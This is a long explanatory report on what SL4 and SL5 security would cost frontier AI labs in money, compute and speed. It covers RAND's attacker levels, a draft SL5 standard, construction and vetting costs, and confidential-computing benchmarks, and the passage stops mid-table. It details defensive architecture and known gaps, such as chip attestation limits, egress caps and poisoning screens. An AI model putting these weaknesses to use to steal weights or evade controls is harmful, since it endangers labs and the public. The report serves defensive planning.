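# What defense-grade security would cost frontier AI labs in money, computing power and speed

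## What does defense-grade security ask of an AI lab?

Defense-grade security means protection strong enough to stop the best-resourced state attackers from stealing or sabotaging a frontier AI lab's models and research. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Governments have long guarded intelligence files with sealed rooms, vetted staff and networks that have no link to the outside world. AI labs hire internationally, work fast and sell access to their models over the internet, so meeting that standard would change much of how they operate. No lab is publicly known to have done it, so most figures for the cost are estimates or forecasts.

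### What there is to steal

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the data, computing power and research. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but might be able to infer that from the weights. *Security*, a conference talk by Thiergart (2025), added that a thief can remove the developer's safety training. Defenders do have the advantage that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which are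 hard to move unnoticed.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, lack the bulk of model weights. They range from architectures and methods of cleaning training data to tricks that make a finished model answer better or run more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. Yet some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences and could leak through an overheard phone call. They are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to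 use it.

For a state, either theft is a shortcut, and stolen insights can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic's position on open-weight models quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. Thiergart expects states to have a motive for sabotage as well as theft as labs hand their research over to AI. Once models do much of the work of improving models, a small lead could grow quickly, and a rival that had already caught up would still gain from sabotaging the other side's systems.

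### Five levels, five attackers

RAND's scale for AI lab security runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5) and defines each level by a type of attacker. A lab is at SL3 if it can probably stop the kind of operation described in the third row below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Duration | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
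| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

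These figures are definitions that RAND worked out with its experts, rough thresholds along a continuum, and not the price of breaking in. Each budget covers a single operation. A state in the last two rows also brings interception of communications, legal cover and hacking tools that it developed for other targets, so its extra cost per attack is low. RAND assumes that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. The SL3 row also covers varied attackers, including a disgruntled senior researcher with almost no budget and a great deal of access.

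To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 security and AI experts, listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, and had experts score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each defense at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method it blocks. The five levels therefore rest on structured expert judgment, and no one has tested them against real attacks.

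SL1 and SL2 require ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, and keeping weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 adds a program against insider threats and lets authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. From SL4 on, a lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It has to use hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and to adopt confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, even from the machine's operator. At SL5 the weights, except for copies in production use, sit on a completely isolated network with protection equal to that for top secret intelligence. RAND also calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It is still less confident about SL5 than SL4, writing that an SL4 system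 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it faces, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five attackers to algorithmic insights, and a lab can choose a different level for each asset, say SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights. This choice greatly affects cost. Weights can be confined to a few machines, but people carry insights in their heads, so the main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their own task requires. The benchmark for insights at the fifth level includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site and a rule that nobody works in more than one top compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights.

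### The draft standard

RAND's benchmarks are too loose to price, and RAND never meant them as a complete standard. The closest thing to a specification is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft whose version 0.1 appeared in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded a year earlier. About 100 engineers and specialists from labs, government and data-center companies take part in the task force's technical track. The draft's acknowledgments list security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not mean endorsement. The task force wants labs to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires starting the slow parts years ahead.

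The draft covers only those slow parts. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and says that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The cost of implementing the draft alone would therefore be a minimum cost for SL5.

The basic requirement is an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any outside network. The lab does all its model development, training and internal use there. The network can cover several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

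The weight enclaves are isolated areas inside this network. They hold the most sensitive weights and every system that touches them directly, which covers training, fine-tuning, inference (running a trained model) and interpretability research (studying a model's inner workings). Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit has to go by encrypted physical media. The paper acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

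Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. Researchers may not code interactively there, typing one command and seeing its result before typing the next. Outside the enclaves, AI models may write and run their own experiments in confined machines without full human review of the code. The task force allows this because it has in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research.

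Hardware at the enclave's boundary also caps how much data can leave per second. This egress cap slows theft even if every other defense fails, because the time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the cap. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. The draft suggests keeping those outputs small, for example by deleting a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. Incoming data waits in a staging area while automated screening looks for material meant to poison or hijack a model, and people review whatever it flags.

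The buildings follow a subset of ICD 705, the US government's rules for SCIFs, where officials handle highly classified information. Any machine with network access to protected information, including a researcher's terminal, must be in such a space, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, sound-insulated shell. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following another person in. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and videoconferencing are forbidden. The draft also requires TEMPEST measures, which stop secrets from leaking through a machine's electromagnetic or power-line signals. These are radio shielding and separately conditioned power for the whole zone, plus shielded racks for enclave machines that handle the protected models. The racks must provide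 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

Accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, must keep the weights safe even when an attacker controls the host computer. To do so, a chip must control access to its own memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. It must also support attestation, a cryptographic proof that the device is genuine and runs only approved software. Thiergart and colleagues find that chips on the market fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on the host's processor for part of this protection, and the threat models for commercial designs exclude physical attacks. Current designs also don't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. A lab cannot add these features after buying the chips, so it has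 to persuade the manufacturer to include them years earlier, before the design is final.

The draft defines five sensitivity levels for staff, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the lab rescreens them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff, the custodians of the weights, accept restrictions on where they work after they leave. Two people, one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must authorize operations on the weights. Two authorized people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone below SenL-5 needs a continuous escort there.

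Taken literally, these rules would require a lab to vet most of its researchers to the top level or find a very large number of escorts, because they put every terminal on the protected network in a Red Zone and allow only weight custodians to be there without an escort. A separate task force document defines the levels in detail, and a later version may well soften this requirement. As written, it could be one of the most expensive in the draft.

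The rules also cover suppliers. A lab must keep an inventory of its suppliers ranked by how critical they are, assess them continuously, pass its security terms down to subcontractors, and buy from several sources where the market allows. It must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery and inspect critical hardware for tampering, with X-rays if necessary.

### What the draft leaves open

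Thiergart and colleagues flag three questions as the most consequential. The first is whether private vetting is good enough for SL5, since companies cannot vet people the way a government can. The second is how to detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. Nobody has a reliable method, so the screening requirement depends partly on future research. The third is whether any long-distance link, however well encrypted, can withstand attack by a top-tier state.

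An appendix adds open questions that affect price more directly, and until they are settled, two competent engineers could arrive at very different totals for the same draft. The draft sets no number for the egress cap. It does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. Suitable accelerators may not exist in time. It is unclear how to screen staff who are not US citizens, and whether the privacy laws of California and Illinois permit the monitoring that the draft assumes. Under the draft, a lab's own security officer certifies the facility, and it is also unclear how much that certificate is worth compared with a government's.

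### Where labs stand now

Labs do not publish their security levels, so the available estimates are informed guesses. In a talk on May 30, 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well below that. She co-leads the task force and deals with the labs directly, but she presented this as her own impression. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an undated essay that discusses events of April 2026, put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with one real SL4 measure, which is to let only approved programs run. It says Anthropic also limits outbound data, but enforces those limits through the network, whereas SL4 would require hardware to enforce them. The essay also describes lapses that fit poorly with a high rating. In April 2026, for example, unauthorized users reached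 Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of any lab. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal for current models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The company's position on isolated networks has shifted. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier commitments, records a February 2026 plan to simulate a research environment under extreme security at very small scale. In May, the company postponed the first phase in favor of broader security work and wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to see how much they reduced productivity,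 though without physical security to the same standard. It also planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

Labs therefore still have roughly two levels to go, the two hardest. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses the task force, writes on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. By default, it expects labs to reach SL5 only after AI has begun to automate AI research, which is when the task force thinks they will need it most.

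### Does anyone agree on what SL4 and SL5 require?

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed about basics above that. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, including states, while others held that no system could ever seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. Almost everything in the draft standard is wasted money if the first group is right, and it is still largely wasted if the second is right, except for whatever delay it causes an attacker.

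The first view is harder to defend. RAND rated eight methods of attack as probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and a lab that stops at SL3 has no particular defense against them. RAND also lists US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program among the well-protected organizations that suffered severe breaches, which is further evidence against the first view but also lends some support to the pessimists. In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible", that it would probably take help from the national security community, and that some of the missing measures might take around five years to develop. The obstacle it stressed was the internet connection that a commercial model needs to serve customers. SL5 may be achievable for a narrower set of uses. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 sites that only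 run trained models, with limited connectivity and fixed software. Research is much harder to secure because its software changes constantly.

The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered output limits an excellent defense with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought them useless and harmful. In the 2026 study of algorithmic insights, several experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential. Across both reports, the most contested measures were the ones that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, on these measures, both camps mostly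 accepted that strong security was needed and would be costly. They disagreed about whether it was worth it, which better cost figures would help them judge.

### Four kinds of cost

The word "cost" covers at least four different things here, and a measure can be cheap in one sense and ruinous in another.

- Building cost is the one-time money and engineering effort: shielded facilities, custom chip features, software rewritten to run in an enclave, the first round of vetting.
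- Running cost is what a lab pays every year to stay secure, for guards, escorts, monitoring, repeat screening and hardware inspections.
- Lost computing power is the share of a lab's chips that security uses up or leaves idle, for example because encryption slows the traffic between accelerators or because data cannot reach them.
- Lost iteration speed is the slowdown in the cycle of idea, experiment and result. A researcher waits for someone to sign a piece of code, or cannot ask the one colleague who knows the answer.

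A lab can sometimes trade money, computing power and speed against one another. Moving a system that needs a lot of data into the enclave uses less of the egress cap and saves researchers' time, but the lab then has to build and staff a larger enclave. The categories also overlap. Fewer usable chips mean fewer experiments per week, so an estimate that adds lost computing power to lost iteration speed can easily count the same loss twice.

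## How much money and engineering effort would it take?

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, puts the price of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, so this is an informed estimate, but it is a single phrase in a proposal to the US government, with no breakdown. It also covers a national building program, not one lab's spending. The government would own the facilities and run them through partnerships with industry, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo wants to start with small pilot sites and a feasibility study that would work out the construction requirements, so the estimate was made before there was a design to price.

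A large AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars even without special security, so the total cost of a secure one means little unless the cost of the security is given separately.

### What an ordinary AI data center costs

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a typical US site with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. That figure spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment, so the full price has to be calculated from the share Epoch counts each year, which is 24% for servers and networking and 13% for the building with its power and cooling systems. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous estimate for 2025–2026, puts everything except the servers at $8 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, with a central figure of $12.5 billion. The source is weak, but its central figure is plausible because it equals $12.50 per watt,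 a little below the $14 to $15 that the consultancy Turner & Townsend found in the world's most expensive markets, according to TechRepublic's *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits*.

At that price, the building accounts for $1.6 billion of the $8.5 billion a year. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion at Epoch's assumed prices and usage, and maintenance, taxes and staff add a little to that. That leaves roughly $6 billion a year for servers and networking, which implies a purchase price of about $25 billion. The whole site then costs around $37.5 billion, one third for the building and two thirds for the servers and networking.

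These numbers could easily be off by a third. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* warns that extensive benchmark data for AI sites does not exist yet. The prices of individual projects can also change a lot. Tolomia (2026) reported that the price of one Oracle campus in Michigan rose from $7 billion to $16 billion in about a year, and the developer did not explain why.

If Nevo means gigawatt-scale sites, most of the money would pay for an ordinary data center. If the facilities were about 100 megawatts, which would normally cost about $4 billion each, most of it would pay for security, unless the program built a great many of them. Nevo doesn't give a size, but the pilots would run models without training them from scratch, which suggests that the full-scale versions are meant for frontier training and would therefore be very large.

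### Building to SCIF standards

Defense construction is the best source of prices for the physical part. Large SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often more than $1,000, according to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026). Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. Both sets of figures are trade rules of thumb, not surveys of finished projects. Prices are high partly because everyone who works on the building must be a US citizen and some need clearances.

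The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) helps planners draw up early budgets. It starts from the cost of a plain office building and adds percentages for the SCIF's size, threat level, shielding and location. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more in the United States, the extra construction adds 70% to the office cost without TEMPEST shielding and 140% with it. "Security administration", which includes the team that watches over the building work, adds another 80% to 130% of the office cost. In the Corps's example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a brigade headquarters, security administration costs $227 per square foot, more than the $202 for the extra construction.

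The guidance expired in 2014, and the rules have tightened since. According to Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, a March 2025 update to ICD 705 added requirements for radio shielding. Holland & Knight (2025) warned landlords that upgrading an existing SCIF to the current standard may cost more than rebuilding it. Defense contractors generally have four or five years to comply, according to Area Development, so an AI lab that started now would probably compete with them for the same cleared builders.

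Secure offices would cost little by the standards of a frontier lab. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a background paper to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading lab worked with model weights in late 2024. Giving each of them 200 square feet of SCIF at $500 to $1,000 per square foot would cost $100 million to $200 million. This is only an illustration, but even several times that amount would be small next to the cost of a $37.5 billion data center.

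### A worked example for one gigawatt

The premium for a secure data center can be written as a product of three numbers:

Extra cost = capital cost × share of capacity hardened × percentage uplift

The capital cost is the $37.5 billion above, or $12.5 billion for the building alone. The share hardened is up to the lab. For the uplift, the Corps's factors are a starting point, provided they apply only to the shell, meaning the structure and site without power and cooling equipment. (A soundproof wall does not make a transformer more expensive.) The anonymous estimate puts the shell at $2.5 billion to $4 billion per gigawatt, which gives three possible uplifts:

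- For the low case, 70% on a $2.5 billion shell comes to $1.75 billion, or about 15% of the cost of the whole building.
- For the middle case, 140% on a $3.25 billion shell comes to $4.55 billion, or about 35%.
- For the high case, 140% for construction plus 130% for security administration on a $4 billion shell comes to $10.8 billion, or about 85%.

The low and middle cases leave out security administration. They assume that a private lab, which certifies its own facility under the draft SL5 standard, would skip most of the surveillance that the government requires during construction. The hardened shares in the table are also assumptions, with 10% representing a small research enclave and 100% the entire site.

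| Case | Share hardened | Uplift | Extra cost if it applies to the building only | Extra cost if it also applies to chips and networking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 15% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | $1.3 billion | $3.9 billion |
| High | 100% | 85% | $10.6 billion | $31.9 billion |

All of these figures are illustrative. They vary widely mainly because the share of the site that is hardened ranges from a tenth to all of it, and a lab can choose that share.

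The last column is always three times the one before it, because the computing equipment costs twice as much as the building. Which column is more accurate depends on how much hardening raises the price of chips. Walls, doors and guards don't affect that price, but a manufacturer would pass on at least some of the cost of the chip security features in the draft standard. An 85% surcharge on chips seems very unlikely to be worth planning for, so $31.9 billion is better read as an upper limit. But even a 10% surcharge on all the site's servers and networking would cost $2.5 billion, nearly twice the middle case for the building. Because chips need replacing sooner than the building, each dollar added to their price costs 24 cents a year at Epoch's rates, compared with 13 cents for a dollar added to the building. And if security features slow the chips down, the lab has to buy more of them to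 do the same work.

The Corps designed its factors for offices, so they could be too high or too low for a data center. The largest size class starts at 50,000 square feet, and a data center is far bigger, so the cost per square foot may well be lower. But it could also be higher, because the draft requires separately conditioned power throughout the protected zone. That is a modest expense in an office, but in a data center it could affect the electrical system, which costs $4 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt according to the anonymous estimate. The factors also leave out the shielded racks.

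Security would probably be a fairly small part of the total cost. Applying the middle uplift, 35% of the building cost, to Nevo's estimate adds about $4.4 billion to harden an entire gigawatt site, roughly a tenth of the resulting $42 billion. The added cost is less than half of the unexplained increase in the price of the Michigan campus.

### Guards, vetting and administration

Running costs start with guards. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires them to respond to alarms within five minutes where protected material is in the open, and within 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers. A working data center can't lock its running racks in containers, so the five-minute rule presumably applies, and guards would have to be on site or very close by at all hours. The standard also requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, which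 takes 17,520 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time staff per zone. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year per zone. A lab could pay for dozens of zones without much effect on an $8.5 billion annual bill, but finding the staff would be harder because they need the highest level of vetting.

Vetting is also cheap for companies of this size. The Pentagon's Defense Security Service budgeted about $241 million in fiscal 2016 for background investigations of staff across the entire contractor industry, on behalf of the Defense Department and 27 other federal agencies. One lab vetting 2,000 people at an assumed $20,000 each would spend $40 million per round. With the draft's rescreening intervals of 13 to 18 months, that would be nearly an annual expense.

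Waiting time is more of a problem. Thiergart considers US clearance procedures too slow to be workable for the AI industry, and labs employ many non-citizens in technical jobs that would be hard to refill. If a researcher who costs a lab $1 million a year spends six months waiting for access, the lost work could cost far more than the investigation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, including by helping with vetting. Officials had also suggested barring labs' foreign employees from access to frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected. Such a rule would hurt labs far more than the minor expense of vetting, because it would cause a major loss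 of staff.

The broadest figures on administrative costs come from the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the US classification system. It estimated that classification cost the government $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that contractors spent another $1.5 billion and that the government's costs had almost doubled since 2009. A year earlier, the government spent $16.89 billion and contractors $1.27 billion, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The office left costs out of its next annual report, an omission that Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) criticized.

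Agencies and contractors estimated these totals themselves, and the totals cover everything from safes to computer systems across very different organizations, so dividing them into a cost per employee or per secret would be meaningless. Still, all US contractors together reported spending less on classification in a year than the middle case above adds to the cost of a single data center with its chips, so ordinary security administration is probably not what would make SL5 expensive for one lab. Contractors also have to comply with CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for cybersecurity, but it protects unclassified information, so its cost would be a poor guide to the cost of SL5.

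The labs' own security budgets would be a better guide to cost than the available headcounts, which are vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) puts the number of researchers working on alignment, safety and security at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the hundreds. Of those three fields, only security is about keeping attackers out.

### The engineering work and who can do it

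The worked example includes the cost of a building and a surcharge on chips, but leaves out the one-time work of inventing things that a lab cannot yet buy. The cost of that work may be the least certain part of the total.

Much of the work is in software. Nevo notes that leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, and proposes auditing the software that AI companies depend on, rewriting weak components and extending formal verification, which means proving by computer that code meets its specification. The hardware proposals include anti-tamper designs, protection against attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or emissions, and confidential computing suited to AI workloads. Nevo wants the hardware research to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, roughly the stage at which a component works in a realistic test setting but is still well short of a product that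 a lab could order by the thousand.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked this kind of work. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth and formal verification ninth. The leaders ranked other projects highest for cost-effectiveness, namely a hub for security resources, specifications for testing by simulated attackers, and playbooks for responding to incidents. This suggests that they see the hardware as important but expensive for what it achieves. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which RAND addressed with an independent review.

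Defense-grade security requires specialists who mostly work in different sectors. On its recruiting page at MATS, a research training program, the SL5 Task Force asks for people who can verify and attest software and hardware, build simple custom hardware, find vulnerabilities specific to AI and run simulated attacks at the SL5 level. A lab would also need experts in TEMPEST, counterintelligence and secure construction, most of whom have spent their careers in or around government. Most AI security experts work in companies, universities and nonprofits, and the Institute for Law & AI found that existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring them into government quickly in a crisis. A project that needs both groups has to move people or knowledge between government and the private and academic sectors. Some of the knowledge may not be available at any price, since the US government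 has declined to share certain anti-tamper technology.

Salaries are unlikely to be the limit. A team of 300 such specialists at an assumed $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, under 4% of the annual cost of one gigawatt. But 300 specialists may not be available to any one lab. The task force's technical track has only about 100 members, and many already have full-time security jobs.

### How long it would take

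Estimates of the time needed run from six months to about five years, mostly because they start the clock at different points.

RAND estimated in 2024 that some of the missing measures would take around five years to develop, or until about 2029. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, slightly later than in May 2025, when Thiergart described the goal as within three years. In the same talk, she said the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years and was "probably about three years late". The task force promises that a lab could then switch to SL5 within six months, but this depends on the buildings, chips and vetted staff already being in place. According to its profile at MATS, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with labs, which may provide some evidence on the schedule before the deadline.

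Nevo proposes that the White House lead a two- to three-year national effort to develop tools that labs could use later if they needed them.

Dean gives the shortest estimate for moving from SL3 to SL5, about 12 months for model weights. The forecast is part of a scenario that assumes the US government makes security a top priority after China steals a leading model, and that defenders have AI systems with superhuman hacking skills. In that scenario, protecting algorithmic insights to the same level takes longer, into 2028. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops. They broadly agreed that labs would need government assistance to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that it would take top-priority assistance and more than six months. These polls are informal opinion, but they give some reason to doubt that any lab could reach SL5 quickly on its own.

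The wait could be much shorter for a lab that only wants to run models at SL5. RAND concluded in August 2026 that developers could already build its inference-only SL5 sites with proven technology. A lab that wants to do research at SL5 has to wait for better chips as well as buildings. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a secure project needs a new data center designed for security from the start, and that the essential infrastructure has lead times of years.

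Opening a data center late also costs money. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt US data center costs more than $500 million over the center's lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. If the cost scales in proportion to capacity, a year's delay to the 300 megawatts hardened in the middle case would cost at least $1.5 billion, slightly more than the $1.3 billion of extra construction.

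## How much computing power would hardening use up?

A hardened data center may also get less work out of the same chips. The best-measured loss comes from confidential computing, which RAND's scale requires from SL4 on. On Nvidia's recent accelerators, it reduces throughput, the work a server finishes per second, by about 1% to more than half. The calculations run at almost full speed, so the spread comes mainly from how the software moves data and instructions.

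### Where confidential computing costs time

An accelerator gets its data and instructions from an ordinary processor, called the host. On larger jobs, several accelerators also exchange results with one another, often many times per step. Confidential computing encrypts much of this traffic, and the encryption takes time.

Transfers from host to accelerator slow down the most. Normally the accelerator reads straight from the host's memory. In confidential mode, the host encrypts the data and copies it into a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the usual fast route on a B300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 55.7 gigabytes per second without protection and 4 to 11 with it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking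 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the limit to the host, where only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each accelerator. The slowdown matters mainly at start-up. A terabyte of weights spread across eight accelerators would take 11 to 31 seconds to load at the protected speeds, instead of about two.

The host's instructions to start a calculation also pass through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds per instruction on an unprotected B200, another Blackwell chip, and 15.7 on a protected one. With eight chips in the protected group, the time rose to about 31 microseconds. The added time matters because a language model can need hundreds of these instructions for each token, the word fragment it writes in one step.

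Waiting causes some of the worst slowdowns in text generation. After each step, the accelerator sends the new token back to the host, which normally prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, ordinary software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the accelerator idle.

Protection also slows the links between accelerators. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18% for direct transfers. In a test of the operation that adds up results across chips, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, or 16%, although the paper gives the drop as 10%. A small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean measured a similar fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell, but they also found 9 to 13 on the previous generation, Hopper, which does not encrypt these links. Most of the fixed delay must therefore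 come from something other than encryption, probably set-up work in Nvidia's closed firmware. If so, Nvidia could reduce it with an update, whereas the loss of bandwidth is harder to fix in software.

Memory protection seems to use very little of the accelerator's capacity. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Hopper's H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted. They wrote that Blackwell encrypts its memory and expected this to add noticeable overhead, but Verma and Drean describe Blackwell's memory as unencrypted too. Either way, Asad and Grunseid found almost no slowdown in calculation on Blackwell's B200, and the protected mode reserved only 0.7 of its 183 gigabytes of memory. The host does encrypt its memory, and Chrapek and colleagues put the performance loss at about 5% to 10% when a protected host runs a model without an accelerator.

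Attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed it at 1.16 seconds on average for a machine with one H200, a later Hopper chip. The checking service ran on the same machine and skipped some verification steps, so a real deployment would take longer, but a few seconds are trivial for a job that runs for days.

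### Why long calculations hide the cost

Many of these delays are fixed, so the loss depends on how much useful work happens between them. If a step takes time T without protection and protection adds time t, the share of throughput lost is

t / (T + t)

In Asad and Grunseid's test of a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200, producing one token for each of eight requests took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. Protection added 2.28 milliseconds to this step, which reduced the server's throughput by about a third. The same delay on a 45-millisecond step would reduce throughput by only 5%. Steps take longer with larger models, longer prompts and more simultaneous requests.

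Engineers can also shrink t by recording a sequence of instructions once, as a "CUDA graph", and replaying it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the host sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it replayed them as a graph. They put the added time at 12 microseconds per instruction. In this test, that accounts for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added per step without a graph, which supports their advice to treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

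Experimental code probably slows down more than finished products do. Researchers often run small jobs and constantly change their programs, which makes it less practical to record a fixed sequence of instructions. Verma and Drean found that sending instructions one by one added 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown in text generation, and that an interpretability tool had to run this way. Under the draft SL5 standard, such tools would run inside the weight enclaves.

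### What the benchmarks found

Studies define overhead in different ways. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a 17.7% gap for one model, measured as a share of the slower, protected throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the loss is 15%. The table converts results to a share of normal throughput where the published figures allow it. "Tuned" means that engineers had adapted the software to confidential mode.

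| Hardware | Model and work | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference, one accelerator** | | | |
| H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral, 7 billion, 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion, 5 requests per second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, short prompts | 26–42% | *EnclaveX* |
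| B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, untuned | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, tuned | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Gemma 4, 31 billion, untuned | 11–22% | Verma and Drean |
| **Inference, several accelerators** | | | |
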